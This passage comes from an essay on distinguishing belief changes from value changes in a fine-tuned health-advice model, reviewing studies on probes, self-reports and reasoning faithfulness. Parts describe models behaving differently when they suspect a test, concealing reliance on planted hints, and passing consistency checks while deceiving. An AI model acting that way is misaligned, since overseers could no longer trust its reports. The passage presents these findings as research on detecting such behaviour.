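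To test whether the added probability had also changed the model's error weights, they made two predictions of how much the prompt would improve its decisions. One used weights estimated from the model's original decisions, and the other used weights estimated again after the prompt. A large gap between the predictions would mean that a sentence meant to change only a belief had also changed the weights. The health company could compare its model's estimated error weight in the same way, though the estimate would depend on the model reporting its credence accurately.

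Adding even an irrelevant sentence to a prompt can change the model's answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a study in which an unrelated passage led models to depart from their trained answer in over 60% of cases. The company therefore needs an irrelevant control sentence, such as "10% of users with these symptoms prefer morning appointments". *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) uses a similar control, replacing a utility that the decision requires with irrelevant text to test whether the model detects the omission.

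### Following a weight and having one

If only the model's values changed, it returns to 68% when the prompt tells it to use an error weight of 19. This shows that it can follow the instruction, but its own weight may still be 4. The company would be wrong to conclude that the model's values had changed back, and users whose conversations lacked the instruction would still get the new advice. The company learns about the model's values from the prompt that states the chance of illness and lets the model decide how bad a missed illness is.

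The model might also fail to follow the instruction. If it kept its own weight of 4, it would still advise a visit 31% of the time, even when the prompt stated both numbers. The company could distinguish this from a habit by raising the stated chance of illness to 50%, which would lead the model to advise a visit 80% of the time. Such failures seem fairly common, since all the models Yamin and colleagues tested had trouble adopting the costs they were given. The instruction may work better in newer models, but the company should test it with several weights before relying on it.

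### Whether the model thinks it is being tested

Worried users rarely state a probability and an error weight, so the altered prompts look rather like test questions. Doubt about whether the user is real needn't change the model's advice by itself, but it can if the model also favors answers that would do well on tests.

Suppose the model's error weight has fallen to 4, but it gives its old careful advice whenever it receives a prompt of this kind. It will advise a visit 68% of the time whether the prompt states the chance of illness, the error weight, or both. If the company tried only the prompt that states the chance, it would wrongly conclude that the belief had changed. Trying the one that states the weight as well would reveal the problem. The return to 68% implies an error weight of 19 when the chance is stated and a credence of 0.10 when the weight is stated, but a model with both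 of those numbers would never have changed its advice.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that such framing can affect behaviour. It gave a small DeepSeek model 2,587 pairs of prompts that set the same task, once as a real situation and once as a hypothetical one. In the hypothetical version, the model refused outright 5.8 percentage points less often, and its reasoning contained about twice as many signs that it suspected a test. Across the models tested, telling them that the situation was real made them less willing to comply, as did telling them that a grader would assess the response.

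We can't tell from these results how large the effect would be for medical advice. The company could make its prompts look more ordinary by having a user quote the 10% figure from a clinic leaflet. It could also use the control sentence about morning appointments, which looks just as much like part of an exam. If that sentence also raised the rate of visits, the figure about illness wouldn't be what restored the old advice.

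### Testing the model on new decisions

The company can run a transfer test, which gives the model a new decision involving either the same fact or the same stakes instead of supplying a number. A changed belief should affect every decision that depends on the fact, even when the stakes differ, while a changed value should affect any decision with the same stakes, regardless of the facts.

Suppose a clinic asks the model whether to keep a dose of a drug ready for each patient with the original symptoms. Only the seriously ill will need it. An unused dose is wasted, but if a needed dose isn't there, a courier can bring one in time at an extra cost of nine doses. The patient is equally well off either way, so the decision depends on the chance of serious illness but not on how bad it is to miss a serious illness. If the model's credence that a patient is seriously ill is 0.10, the odds multiplied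 by 9 equal 1, and the model should recommend keeping a dose half the time. If its credence is 0.023, the result is 0.21, and the model should recommend keeping a dose only 17% of the time.

The company can then ask about an unrelated illness that never came up in the fine-tuning and to which the old model gave a credence of 0.20. The model again has to weigh a missed illness against a needless visit.

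| New decision | Before fine-tuning | Belief changed | Value changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a dose ready for the original illness | 50% | 17% | 50% |
| Advise a visit for the unrelated illness | 83% | 83% | 50% |

This test assumes that the model uses the same belief in every task. Suppose the model makes one estimate when it talks to users and another when it plans a clinic's stock, and fine-tuning lowered only the first. When planning stock, it would still recommend keeping a dose half the time, and the company would wrongly rule out a change in belief. The test makes a similar assumption about values. If the error weight fell only for the original symptoms, the model's advice about the unrelated illness wouldn't change. But it is hard to call a concern for health a stable value if it disappears for just one set of symptoms.

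A broad belief could also look like a changed value. If the model now thinks that everyone who writes to it exaggerates, it may also divide the odds of the unrelated illness by 4.75 and advise a visit 50% of the time. The company could guard against this by giving the model a test result that makes the chance of the unrelated illness 20% however the user describes it. The belief about exaggeration would then not affect the advice, but a lower error weight still would.

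There is some evidence that a trained preference can carry over to new choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) trained an open model towards two known levels of risk aversion and accurately recovered both levels from choices among options that had not appeared in training. This supports the transfer test for similar decisions, but it is weaker evidence on whether a preference learned from medical advice would also affect advice about a gas leak.

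### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder provide the best evidence that one belief can serve many tasks. For 500 cases in each of three domains, they used a single credence to link each model's three probability judgments about a case with its 13 decisions.

Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. In one set, the first version was an instruction to screen a patient if the chance of kidney disease was at least 5%. In the second, failing to screen someone with the disease was 19 times as bad as screening someone without it. In the third, the model could take a bet that won 19 points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. An agent that maximises the expected result should make the same choice in all three. The other sets used ratios of 2, 4 and 9.

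Smolin and Wilder assumed that the log odds of saying yes to a decision were

α + β × log(z/(1 − z)).

Here z is the credence, α is how readily the model answers yes to that kind of prompt, and β is how strongly its answer depends on the credence. The rule used for the health model is the special case where β is 1 and α is the logarithm of the error weight. In capable models, a credence inferred from the probability judgments could predict the decisions, and one inferred from the decisions could predict the judgments, typically explaining 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers.

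They then used the formula to predict answers for a wording or a domain they had left out when fitting it. For the most capable models, the predictions still put almost all the answers in the right order and explained roughly 60 to 80% of the variation. Allowing each case two hidden numbers instead of one didn't improve the predictions. If the models had used one estimate to answer questions and a separate one to make decisions, a second number should have helped.

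Weaker models showed framing effects, meaning their decisions depended on which of the matched wordings they saw. They often needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to make the same choice in another form. Smolin and Wilder suggest that this could be risk aversion. Another possible explanation is that points may matter less to the model when the patient is ill. If they mattered half as much, the model would accept the 19-point bet only when its credence was above 0.095, rather than the intended 0.05. These effects largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model tested for them. A company with a weaker model should therefore keep the same wording before and after fine-tuning, since a new wording alone could change the decisions.

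The study tests whether a model's answers fit together at one time, and doesn't examine what fine-tuning changes. The company could adapt it as follows:

1. Give the old and new versions the same 500 users and the same set of prompts.
2. Use the prompts that state a decision threshold to put both versions' credences on a common scale.
3. Compare the credences, and then compare the thresholds in decisions for which the prompt states no stakes.

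If the belief changed, the credence for the original symptoms should fall from 0.10 to 0.023 while the threshold stays at 0.05. If the value changed, the credence should stay the same and the threshold should rise to 0.20. The second step assumes that both versions follow a stated threshold equally well. Smolin and Wilder instead set their scale by the probability each model reports, so their method could show a change in belief even if fine-tuning changed only how the model reports probabilities. The company would also need more decisions without stated stakes, since the original study has only one per case.

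### Finding a belief through a proxy

The company may want to measure the model's credence without assuming that points are worth the same whether a user is ill or well. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, offers a way to do this. His example is a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover. Like Mr Smith's bets, hers don't reveal her credence, because money would be worth more to her if he recovered.

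Her husband enters a trial in which he has a 50% chance of getting a new drug and otherwise gets a placebo. She doesn't know which he got. This is the proxy, a second uncertain event that is connected with the first. She is asked how likely it is that he got the drug if he recovers, and how likely it is if he doesn't. Suppose she answers 0.80 and 0.40. If x is her credence that he will recover, her answers must fit the known 50% chance of getting the drug:

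0.80x + 0.40(1 − x) = 0.50.

So x is 0.25. Her credence that he both gets the placebo and recovers is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. Dividing by the 0.50 chance of the placebo gives 0.10, so she thought he had a 0.10 chance of recovering without the drug.

The key assumption is that once she knows whether her husband has recovered, she doesn't care whether he got the drug or the placebo. Money is then worth the same to her in both cases, so her bets on which one he got can reveal her beliefs about the drug. Her choices can't prove this assumption, but it is much easier to accept than the claim that she values money equally whether or not he can walk. She must also accept the 50% figure and think that the drug affects his chances of recovery and the placebo doesn't.

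The method can also reveal her utilities. Suppose she doesn't mind whether she buys insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If we assumed that money was equally valuable to her whether or not he recovers, we would infer a credence of 0.90 that he will recover. But her actual credence is 0.10, so a dollar must be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as it is if he stays paralysed.

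For the health model, the proxy could be a harmless blood marker that is more common among the seriously ill. Suppose the company tells the model that 26% of users with these symptoms have the marker, then asks how common it is among those who are ill and how common it is among those who are well. The company awards points for accuracy on the first question only if the user turns out to be ill, and on the second only if the user turns out to be well. This method requires only that the points be worth the same whether or not the user has the marker, so they no longer have to be worth the same in illness and health.

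If the model answers 80% for ill users and 20% for healthy ones, its credence in illness is 0.10. If it answers 80% and 24.7%, its credence is 0.023. A difference of less than five percentage points in one answer therefore separates the two explanations, so a small error in that answer could mislead the company. When the illness is rare, this problem remains even if the marker is much more common in one group.

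The model's beliefs must also be consistent with each other. It might have learned the figures of 80% and 20% from a textbook, accept the company's figure of 26%, and still advise users as if only 2.3% of them were ill. The calculation would then give 0.10, and the company would miss the changed belief.

### Measuring values during training

*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) estimated how the weights on different aims change during training. Models were given stories in which, for example, someone asks what a friend thinks of a cake. The prompt includes the rating the friend would give the cake, out of five stars, and the model chooses one of eight remarks, such as "not amazing".

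The researchers fitted the choices with a formula developed to explain polite speech in people. The formula scores each remark on how well it conveys the rating, how good it will make the listener feel, and how well it shows the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The model is more likely to choose a remark with a higher weighted total of these scores. The weights describe how the model trades off the three aims.

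They trained two open models, Qwen and Llama, on two feedback datasets with two training methods, for eight combinations in total, and estimated the weights at regular points during training. The weights changed most in the first quarter. The starting model appeared to affect the final weights more than the feedback or the training method did. But the dataset that rewarded truthfulness and following instructions led to more weight on conveying the rating than the one that emphasised harmlessness. If the health company saved versions of its model during fine-tuning, it could also see when the error weight began to fall, provided it had the model's credence at each point.

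Murthy and colleagues avoid part of that problem by stating the number of stars, so the model doesn't have to judge the cake, but they have to assume that it accepts the rating. They also measure how the model interprets the words by asking it yes-or-no questions about whether each remark describes each rating. This helps check whether training changed what "not amazing" means to the model without changing its values.

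The formula assumes how a listener will interpret a remark and what she will infer about the speaker's motives. If training taught a model that people hear "not amazing" as an insult, it might stop using the phrase, and the formula could count this as more concern for the listener's feelings. In one version of the task, the model has to say what the friend would most likely say. It could answer by predicting a person's behaviour, so its answers might reflect its beliefs about people's values more than its own values. In the other two versions, the model has to say what it would say itself or what the user should say. The study's main results average over all three.

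In a separate experiment on commercial models, the researchers told the models to be informative, to make the listener feel good, or to do both. The estimated weights moved in the expected directions, but further than they do in people given the same aims. *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy and Qian, 2025) concludes that simple prompts can easily manipulate models' values. But the models were following the prompt, so the result may instead show that they are very obedient. The training experiment used no such instructions, so its weights are better evidence of what the models favoured by default.

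## Reported probabilities and stated reasons

The company could start with the nurse's question and ask both versions of the model how likely a user with the original symptoms is to be seriously ill. A fall from 10% to about 2% would favour the belief explanation.

That holds only if the number the model reports is the credence that drives its advice. The two could differ, because the report and the advice are separate outputs and training can alter either one. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's reports vary with the reasoning it has just written, so the company should average many reports.

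### Testing reports against decisions

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised a way to test whether a model's reported probabilities fit its decisions, without assuming a particular utility function. They ask the model for a probability and a decision about the same patient, in separate conversations so that neither answer can influence the other. They compare both answers with the patient's true condition, which the model never sees.

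The first condition is that once we know the report, we should learn nothing more from the decision about whether the patient is ill. Suppose fine-tuning taught the health model to report a 2% chance of serious illness for everyone, while its advice still depended on how worrying the symptoms were. Take four equally large groups of users whose actual chances are 2%, 10%, 30% and 50%, and assume the model's credences match these chances and its error weight is 4. Of the users it sends to the doctor, 34% will be seriously ill, compared with 14% of those it tells to wait, so the advice must depend on information that the report leaves out.

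The second condition is that as the reported probability of illness rises, the model should more often choose options that are better if the patient is ill. With three or more options, we can give each option a number for how much more useful it is when the patient is ill than when she isn't. The average of these numbers over the model's choices should rise with the reported probability. The researchers don't fix the numbers in advance, so a model fails only if no set of numbers works.

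The second condition is needed because a model that reported random probabilities and made random decisions would meet the first. We could learn nothing about the patient from its decisions, whether or not we knew the probabilities it reported.

Yamin and colleagues prove that a model meets both conditions only if its data could have come from a roughly rational agent who held the reported beliefs. Roughly rational agents include those who choose partly at random and those who are reluctant to depart from a habit.

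The researchers tested the four model configurations that they later used in their study of penalties, on 200 cases from each of the same four medical areas. All 16 combinations of model and area failed the first condition. To measure how badly they failed, the researchers predicted each patient's true medical condition from the report alone, and then from the report and the decision together.

| Model | Average reduction in squared prediction error when the decision is added | Areas in which choices clearly moved in order with reports |
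|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 5% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5% | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6% | 2 of 4 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 15% | 2 of 4 |

The averages for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning are too uncertain to exclude zero. Both averages also combine areas with very different results. Adding DeepSeek-R1's decision reduced the error by 22% for heart disease but not at all for diabetes. Only one combination, Llama-4 Scout on children's fevers, clearly violated the second condition, and the remaining six were inconclusive. For the stronger models, a reported probability contains most of the information about the patient that the decisions provide, but the health company would have to check this for its own model and symptoms.

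### What a model can pass without showing

A uniform shift in the reports would not affect either condition. Suppose fine-tuning changed the health model's error weight but not its beliefs, and also taught it to divide the odds by 4.75 whenever it states a probability. It would report 0.4%, 2.3%, 8.3% and 17.4% for the four groups. Each group would still have its own number, in the right order, so the model would pass just as it would with honest reports. This is the error the company most needs to rule out. Yamin and colleagues describe a pass as closer to failing to refute the report than to proving it, and say a sophisticated enough agent could pass while deceiving us.

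The test also requires that utility depend only on the option chosen and whether the patient is ill, not on other details of the case. Without this restriction, we could explain any set of decisions by assigning the highest utility to whichever option the model chose in each case, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy planner does. That explanation would need no belief about illness, so no decision could count against a reported belief.

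But the restriction excludes a real possibility. Suppose the model reports 10% for smokers and non-smokers alike, but regards a missed illness in a smoker as worse. If smokers are ill more often, its advice will carry information about illness that its reports don't, and it will fail the first condition. We would conclude that it privately thinks smokers are at greater risk, when it only considers missing their illnesses worse. Yamin and colleagues accept that no observation of this kind could distinguish these explanations, and choose to count the extra information as belief. They therefore concede the underdetermination argument for individual cases and settle the question by convention. The convention is sensible for checking reports, but it can misclassify a change in values as a change in belief if the change affects some symptoms more than others.

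Another way to check whether a reported probability already drives a model's decisions is to give it back to the model. In their later study, Yamin and colleagues added the probability a model had reported in one conversation to the decision prompt in another. The models became more decisive, and the trade-offs inferred from their choices changed substantially, which should not have happened if they had already been using that probability. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the share of decisions that fitted its reported probabilities and inferred costs rose from 75% to 100%. A reported probability seems to guide a model's choices more closely when it is written in the prompt.

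### Asking for the error weight

The company could also ask the model how many times worse a missed illness is than a needless visit. The answers are much less reliable than reports of probability. Yamin and colleagues asked each model how much weight it gave to each kind of error, and the stated weight on missed illness was usually higher than the weight its decisions implied. The stated weights, combined with the reported probabilities, matched between 24% and 60% of a model's decisions. Weights inferred from the decisions matched between 61% and 82%. The inferred weights had an advantage because the researchers had fitted them to those decisions, but the gap was large for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, at 24% against 82%.

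The values a model expresses also depend on the form of the question. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the values five small models favoured when picking a side in everyday dilemmas with the values they put first when listing arguments. The two rankings were weakly correlated, and training the models to follow human preferences improved the match only modestly. A one-word answer about the importance of missed illness may therefore give the company little evidence of which value shapes a page of advice.

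A model's answers can agree with one another and still not match what it does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a ranking of outcomes to the choices of seven models and correctly predicted 94% of their other choices between outcomes, but found a gap between those preferences and the models' behavior. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* found a similar mismatch when it used models' answers to predict how games would end, most consistently for the model's own payoff.

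One advantage of asking about the chance of illness, compared with these questions about values, is that the model can answer without knowing anything about itself, because the question is about patients.

### Reasons that cause and reasons that follow

The health model may also give a reason for its advice. "You can wait, because this is rarely serious" cites a belief, while "You can wait, because a visit would probably waste your afternoon" cites something closer to a value. On Davidson's account, either reason explains the advice only if it caused the model to give that advice. A model that has already written "you can wait" can add a plausible reason whether or not that reason influenced the advice, and it may have learned the wording from the fine-tuning conversations.

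Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is more plausible as a cause of the answer than an explanation written afterward, because the network takes it as input when producing the answer. But the answer might already be determined before the network writes any reasoning. Researchers can test this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes, then checking whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did so with earlier Claude models and found that the effect varied greatly between tasks.

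A more common test gives the model a hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, put 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with various hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another was that it came from a stolen answer key. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the answer given in the hint. Young had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

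The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of these cases, from 40% for the worst model to 90% for the best. It acknowledged the stolen key 79% of the time, but acknowledged a claim that the model had given the same answer before only 36% of the time. In 2025, Chen and colleagues had found much lower rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is higher, at 75%, perhaps partly because his hints were more explicit.

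The measured rate of acknowledgement also depends heavily on the judge. For the professor hint, Claude detected acknowledgements in 54% of cases, while keyword matching combined with a panel of three other models detected them in 97%. We should therefore treat any single rate with caution.

Models mention hints far less often in their final answers than in their reasoning. In a rough keyword count, about 88% of the reasoning texts and 29% of the final answers mentioned the hint. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, although they might leave it out of a multiple-choice answer for brevity. Either way, the company would learn more from the model's reasoning than from the explanation the model gives a user.

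Whether a model's stated reasoning mentions a hint is also an imperfect sign of what caused the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to consider a good argument it had overlooked, which might then determine its answer. The paper also notes that a model may mention a hint only while checking a finished answer, without having relied on it.

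The health company faces a harder problem. A model can quote a hint because the hint is a sentence in the prompt. If fine-tuning lowered the error weight, no sentence in the prompt describes that change, so a model that always acknowledged hints might still not mention it.

### Explanations as predictions

One can avoid some of these difficulties by asking whether an explanation helps us predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case, first without seeing the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

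(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the predictions were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain would be one third. The actual gains ranged from 11% on moral dilemmas to 37% on questions about diabetes. A model's own explanation also improved predictions more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer, by 2 to 4 percentage points. This advantage is small, but it suggests that the explanations contain some information about the particular model that wrote them.

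Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men when swerving would have killed four women. Its stated reason was that it avoided active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women, so that principle did not fully explain its first choice. The health company could test the stated reason "this is rarely serious" in the same way, by giving a higher chance of illness in the prompt and checking whether the model's advice changes.

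### Whether a model describes itself

The company might ask a more general question, such as how often the model would tell a user to ignore a dangerous symptom. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested such self-descriptions on 12 model configurations from six developers. They measured how often each one showed certain behaviors across many situations, such as giving up a correct answer under pressure or breaking a company's rules. They then asked each one to predict its own rates and computed the correlation between the predictions and the measurements, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

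| What they used to predict a model's behaviour | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Its description of itself, given only an outline of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its prediction about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its prediction about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
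| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

When models described themselves, they mostly described AI assistants in general. The most capable models were not clearly better at describing themselves. Asking about "you" also biased the answers. Models put their own rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than those of a generic assistant. The health company wants to know how the new version differs from the old one, but if both versions describe a typical assistant, their answers will be the same even if their values differ.

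Blandfort and Pawar also cite five studies in which stated preferences or values predicted behaviour in particular settings, including one by Slama and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute. Four other studies they cite found persistent gaps between what models said and what they did. Blandfort and Pawar object that none of these studies compared the model's statements with a generic description of an AI assistant. A model that says it values honesty and then behaves honestly may be typical of AI assistants in both respects.

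This result can be reconciled with the advantage that Mayne's team found. The explanations in that study concerned one answer and helped predict answers to very similar cases, while Blandfort and Pawar asked for a rate over many situations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model may have access to what it is computing for a single prompt, but that no single computation contains its general tendencies. If that is right, the company should trust the model's report of one user's risk of illness more than its report of how much it cares for users in general.

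### When fine-tuning changes the reports

A further difficulty is that fine-tuning can change what a model reports, either along with or instead of what drives its decisions. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. The trained models described themselves as more agreeable and less neurotic, but these self-descriptions predicted little about how they behaved in tasks. Only about 24% of the links between self-described traits and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the expected direction, when chance would give 50%.

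Broad personality questionnaires may be part of the problem. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) notes that they have limited power to predict behaviour in any case, and compares them with questions about a specific act. It would be better for the health company to ask the model what it would tell a particular user than whether it is cautious.

There is also evidence that reports can follow a change in values. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 characters with random preferences, such as a Macbeth who gave a certain weight to ceiling height when choosing a flat. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without stating the weights. When they later asked the models for the weights, the answers correlated with the weights estimated from the models' own choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.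 Before fine-tuning, the correlations were close to zero.

This is the most encouraging result for the company, since its own training also consisted of examples. But the researchers don't claim that the models found the weights by introspection. Fine-tuning may have taught the models to make the choices and, as a side effect, to give matching reports that don't depend on whatever produced the choices. It is also unclear whether the weights were the models' own values. A model might have learned what Macbeth likes, which is a belief about a character.

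A second round of training, on examples of correct reports, raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 and made the models more accurate about characters that had not appeared in the first round. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe their own internal workings and found that a model generally learned to do this better than another model could do it for that model. But such training needs correct answers, and the health company doesn't know the correct answer about its model. If it trained the model to report an error weight of 19, the model would probably report 19 whatever weight it used.

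The company can partly protect itself by pairing the model's report with a decision that depends on the same belief but not on the error weight, such as the clinic's choice about whether to keep a dose of a drug ready. The table shows what to expect under each of four ways fine-tuning could have changed the advice.

| What fine-tuning changed | Reported chance of illness | How often the model recommends keeping a dose |
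|---|---|---|
| Belief, and the report with it | 2.3% | 17% |
| Belief, but not the report | 10% | 17% |
| Error weight only | 10% | 50% |
| Error weight, and also the report | 2.3% | 50% |

The second row could occur if the model learned the 10% figure from a textbook and still repeats it. The fourth could occur if the model picked up only the phrase "this is rarely serious" from its training answers. In both rows, someone relying on the report alone would choose the wrong explanation.

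### A report also needs interpreting

Davidson would add that we can't use a report as evidence of belief until we have interpreted it. Because meaning and belief depend on each other, an answer of 2% might reflect a narrower use of "seriously ill" rather than a different belief about the risk. We must also assume that the model is trying to state what it believes, because reporting a number, like giving the advice, is an action that depends on a desire as well as a belief.

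A simple case shows how much this can matter. Suppose the model has a credence p that the user is ill, and states the number r that makes

p × v × (1 − r)² + (1 − p) × r²

as small as possible. The first part is the expected cost of stating too low a number to someone who is ill, and the second is the expected cost of stating too high a number to someone who is well. The weight v is how many times more the first kind of error matters. The best r has odds equal to v times the odds of illness. If v is 1, the model states its credence. But if it minds alarming a healthy user 4.75 times as much as it minds reassuring an ill one, a model with a credence of 0.10 will state 0.023. A change in values would then have lowered the reported probability to exactly the figure that the belief explanation predicts.

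The company can reduce this risk by asking when no user is there to be alarmed, as the nurse does, and by saying that only accuracy matters. Yamin and colleagues compared their ordinary question with one that announced a penalty equal to the squared error of the estimate. An agent minimises its expected penalty under this rule by stating its true credence. GPT-5's and DeepSeek-R1's answers differed between the two questions about as much as they did when the ordinary question was repeated. Llama-4 Scout's answers changed much more. If a model gives the same estimate whatever it thinks the number is for, the estimate is less likely to serve an aim other than accuracy.

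### When reports still help

A reported probability can favour one explanation without settling the matter. Suppose the company thinks there is a 90% chance that the reported probability would fall from 10% to about 2% if the belief had changed. It puts that chance at 30% if only the error weight had changed, because the model might copy the reassuring tone of its training answers. A fall would then triple the odds of the belief explanation over the value explanation (0.90 divided by 0.30). If the reported probability stays at 10%, the odds of the value explanation over the belief explanation rise sevenfold (0.70 divided by 0.10).

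With these invented figures, a reported probability that stays the same despite the training is more informative than one that falls in line with it. To make a fall more informative, the company could remove every sentence about how common or serious the illness is from the training answers, leaving only the advice to wait, and fine-tune a second copy of the old model on the edited answers. If that copy also reported 2%, it could not simply be repeating a phrase from its training.

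## Evidence from inside the model

Fine-tuning can directly change what a model says, including the probabilities it reports. But the company can also record every number the network computes while producing a reply. If some pattern in those numbers tracks how likely a user is to be seriously ill, the company could compare the old and new versions without asking either one for a probability.

### Training a probe

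A probe is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from a model's internal activity. The company could build one for "this patient is seriously ill" in four steps:

1. Collect messages from several thousand past patients whose outcomes are known.
2. Run each message through the old model and record the activations at one layer, just before the reply begins.
3. Find a multiplier for each activation, plus a constant, so that the total predicts the log odds of serious illness as well as possible.
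4. Check the predictions on patients left out of step 3.

The multipliers define a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far the model's state lies along it. The probe does not take the patient's message as input. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to working out from a brain scan alone whether someone believes a claim.

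A probe has thousands of multipliers to adjust, so it could find a pattern that the model never learned. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) checked for this with probes that told true statements from false ones in Llama-3.1-8B. On one dataset the probes made no errors, but they did hardly better than chance when random numbers replaced the model's weights, so the structure they had found came from the model's training.

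A probe may still detect only what the wording of the message reveals. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied six open models before and after post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. One task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes could tell the texts apart, but simple classifiers that counted words did at least as well. If a word-counting classifier matched the health company's probe, the probe might be detecting only the symptoms in the message, not an estimate the model had formed from them.

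### Reading the same probe in both versions

The obvious test is to fit the probe on the old model and apply it to the fine-tuned one. If fine-tuning changed the model's beliefs, the log odds of illness should fall by 1.56, the natural logarithm of 4.75, and the probe's reading for the original symptoms should drop from 0.10 to 0.023. If fine-tuning changed only the model's values, the reading should stay at 0.10.

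The company must leave the probe unchanged. If it refitted the probe on the new model with the same patients, the constant would rise by 1.56 to match the outcomes, and the reading would return to 0.10 even though the model's estimate had fallen. Laubrock also moves probes between versions, but first rescales each version's activations by their own averages. This is reasonable for testing whether the same direction separates two classes of text, but it would hide a fall that was the same for every patient.

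The reading may fall even if the model's estimate hasn't changed, because fine-tuning could store the same estimate along a slightly different direction, which the old probe would misread. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found some evidence against this in Llama-3.1-8B, where the directions for truth were very similar before and after post-training, and probes trained on the original model still worked on the later versions. But a probe can still separate true statements from false ones after all its readings have shifted modestly, and the company is looking for a modest shift. The company could fine-tune another copy of the old model on unrelated conversations to measure how far the reading drifts when nothing in the training should change the estimate.

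The labels cause a worse problem. They marked which patients were ill, so the probe could have learned to read anything in the old model that correlated with illness. One such thing is the model's readiness to advise a visit, which combines the odds of illness with the error weight and fell by the same amount under both explanations. A probe that read this readiness would drop to 0.023 even if the model's belief hadn't changed. To prevent this, the company could train the probe on prompts that state a wide range of error weights, so that the patients the model is most ready to send to a doctor aren't always the ones most likely to be ill.

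If the probe's reading doesn't fall, the model may still contain the information but not use it. Laubrock scored both probes and models' answers on a scale where 0 is chance and a negative score means the texts are in the wrong order. The median probe scored 1.35 on chat messages and 2.66 on newspaper articles. The models' answers often scored near or below zero, and Qwen3-8B scored −1.01 on the newspaper articles after post-training. Post-training lowered the answers' score by an average of 0.34 across the six model families.

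For negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", post-training had the opposite effect. Probes could read whether a statement was true almost perfectly in every model, but several of the original models did not use this information in their answers until after post-training. Laubrock also added about 2,000 correctly labelled news articles to one model's fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook texts and got worse on chat messages, but what probes could read from the texts changed little. The health company's few thousand conversations could likewise have changed how its model turns an estimate into advice.

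*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a gap of this kind in medical triage. The information inside Qwen 2.5 7B was nearly perfect, but the model's answers had a sensitivity of 0.451, so they caught fewer than half of the cases they should have. The model may have failed to use the information, but a model that made accurate estimates and gave little weight to missed cases would also miss many, because it would act only on the most likely ones. Laubrock's score avoids this ambiguity because it depends only on how the answers rank the texts, not on the model's cutoff. The score can't tell the health company which of its two explanations is right, since both rank the patients identically.

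### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein set out four standards that an internal state should meet, at least roughly, before we call it a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right where we would expect the model to be right. The company should test this on illnesses that never came up in the fine-tuning. If the belief explanation is correct, we would expect the new model's reading for the original symptoms to be wrong, so strictly requiring accuracy there would rule out the belief the company is looking for.

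Accuracy alone is too weak a test of whether a probe detects truth. Earlier researchers had trained probes to recognise true statements, using sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. They point out that on any set of settled facts, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online.

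Testing for coherence would have revealed the problem with those probes. If the reading for "this patient is seriously ill" is 0.10, the reading for "this patient is not seriously ill" should be about 0.90. After a change in belief, the readings should be about 0.023 and 0.977. The reading for "seriously ill and feverish" should never exceed the reading for "seriously ill", and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change its reading.

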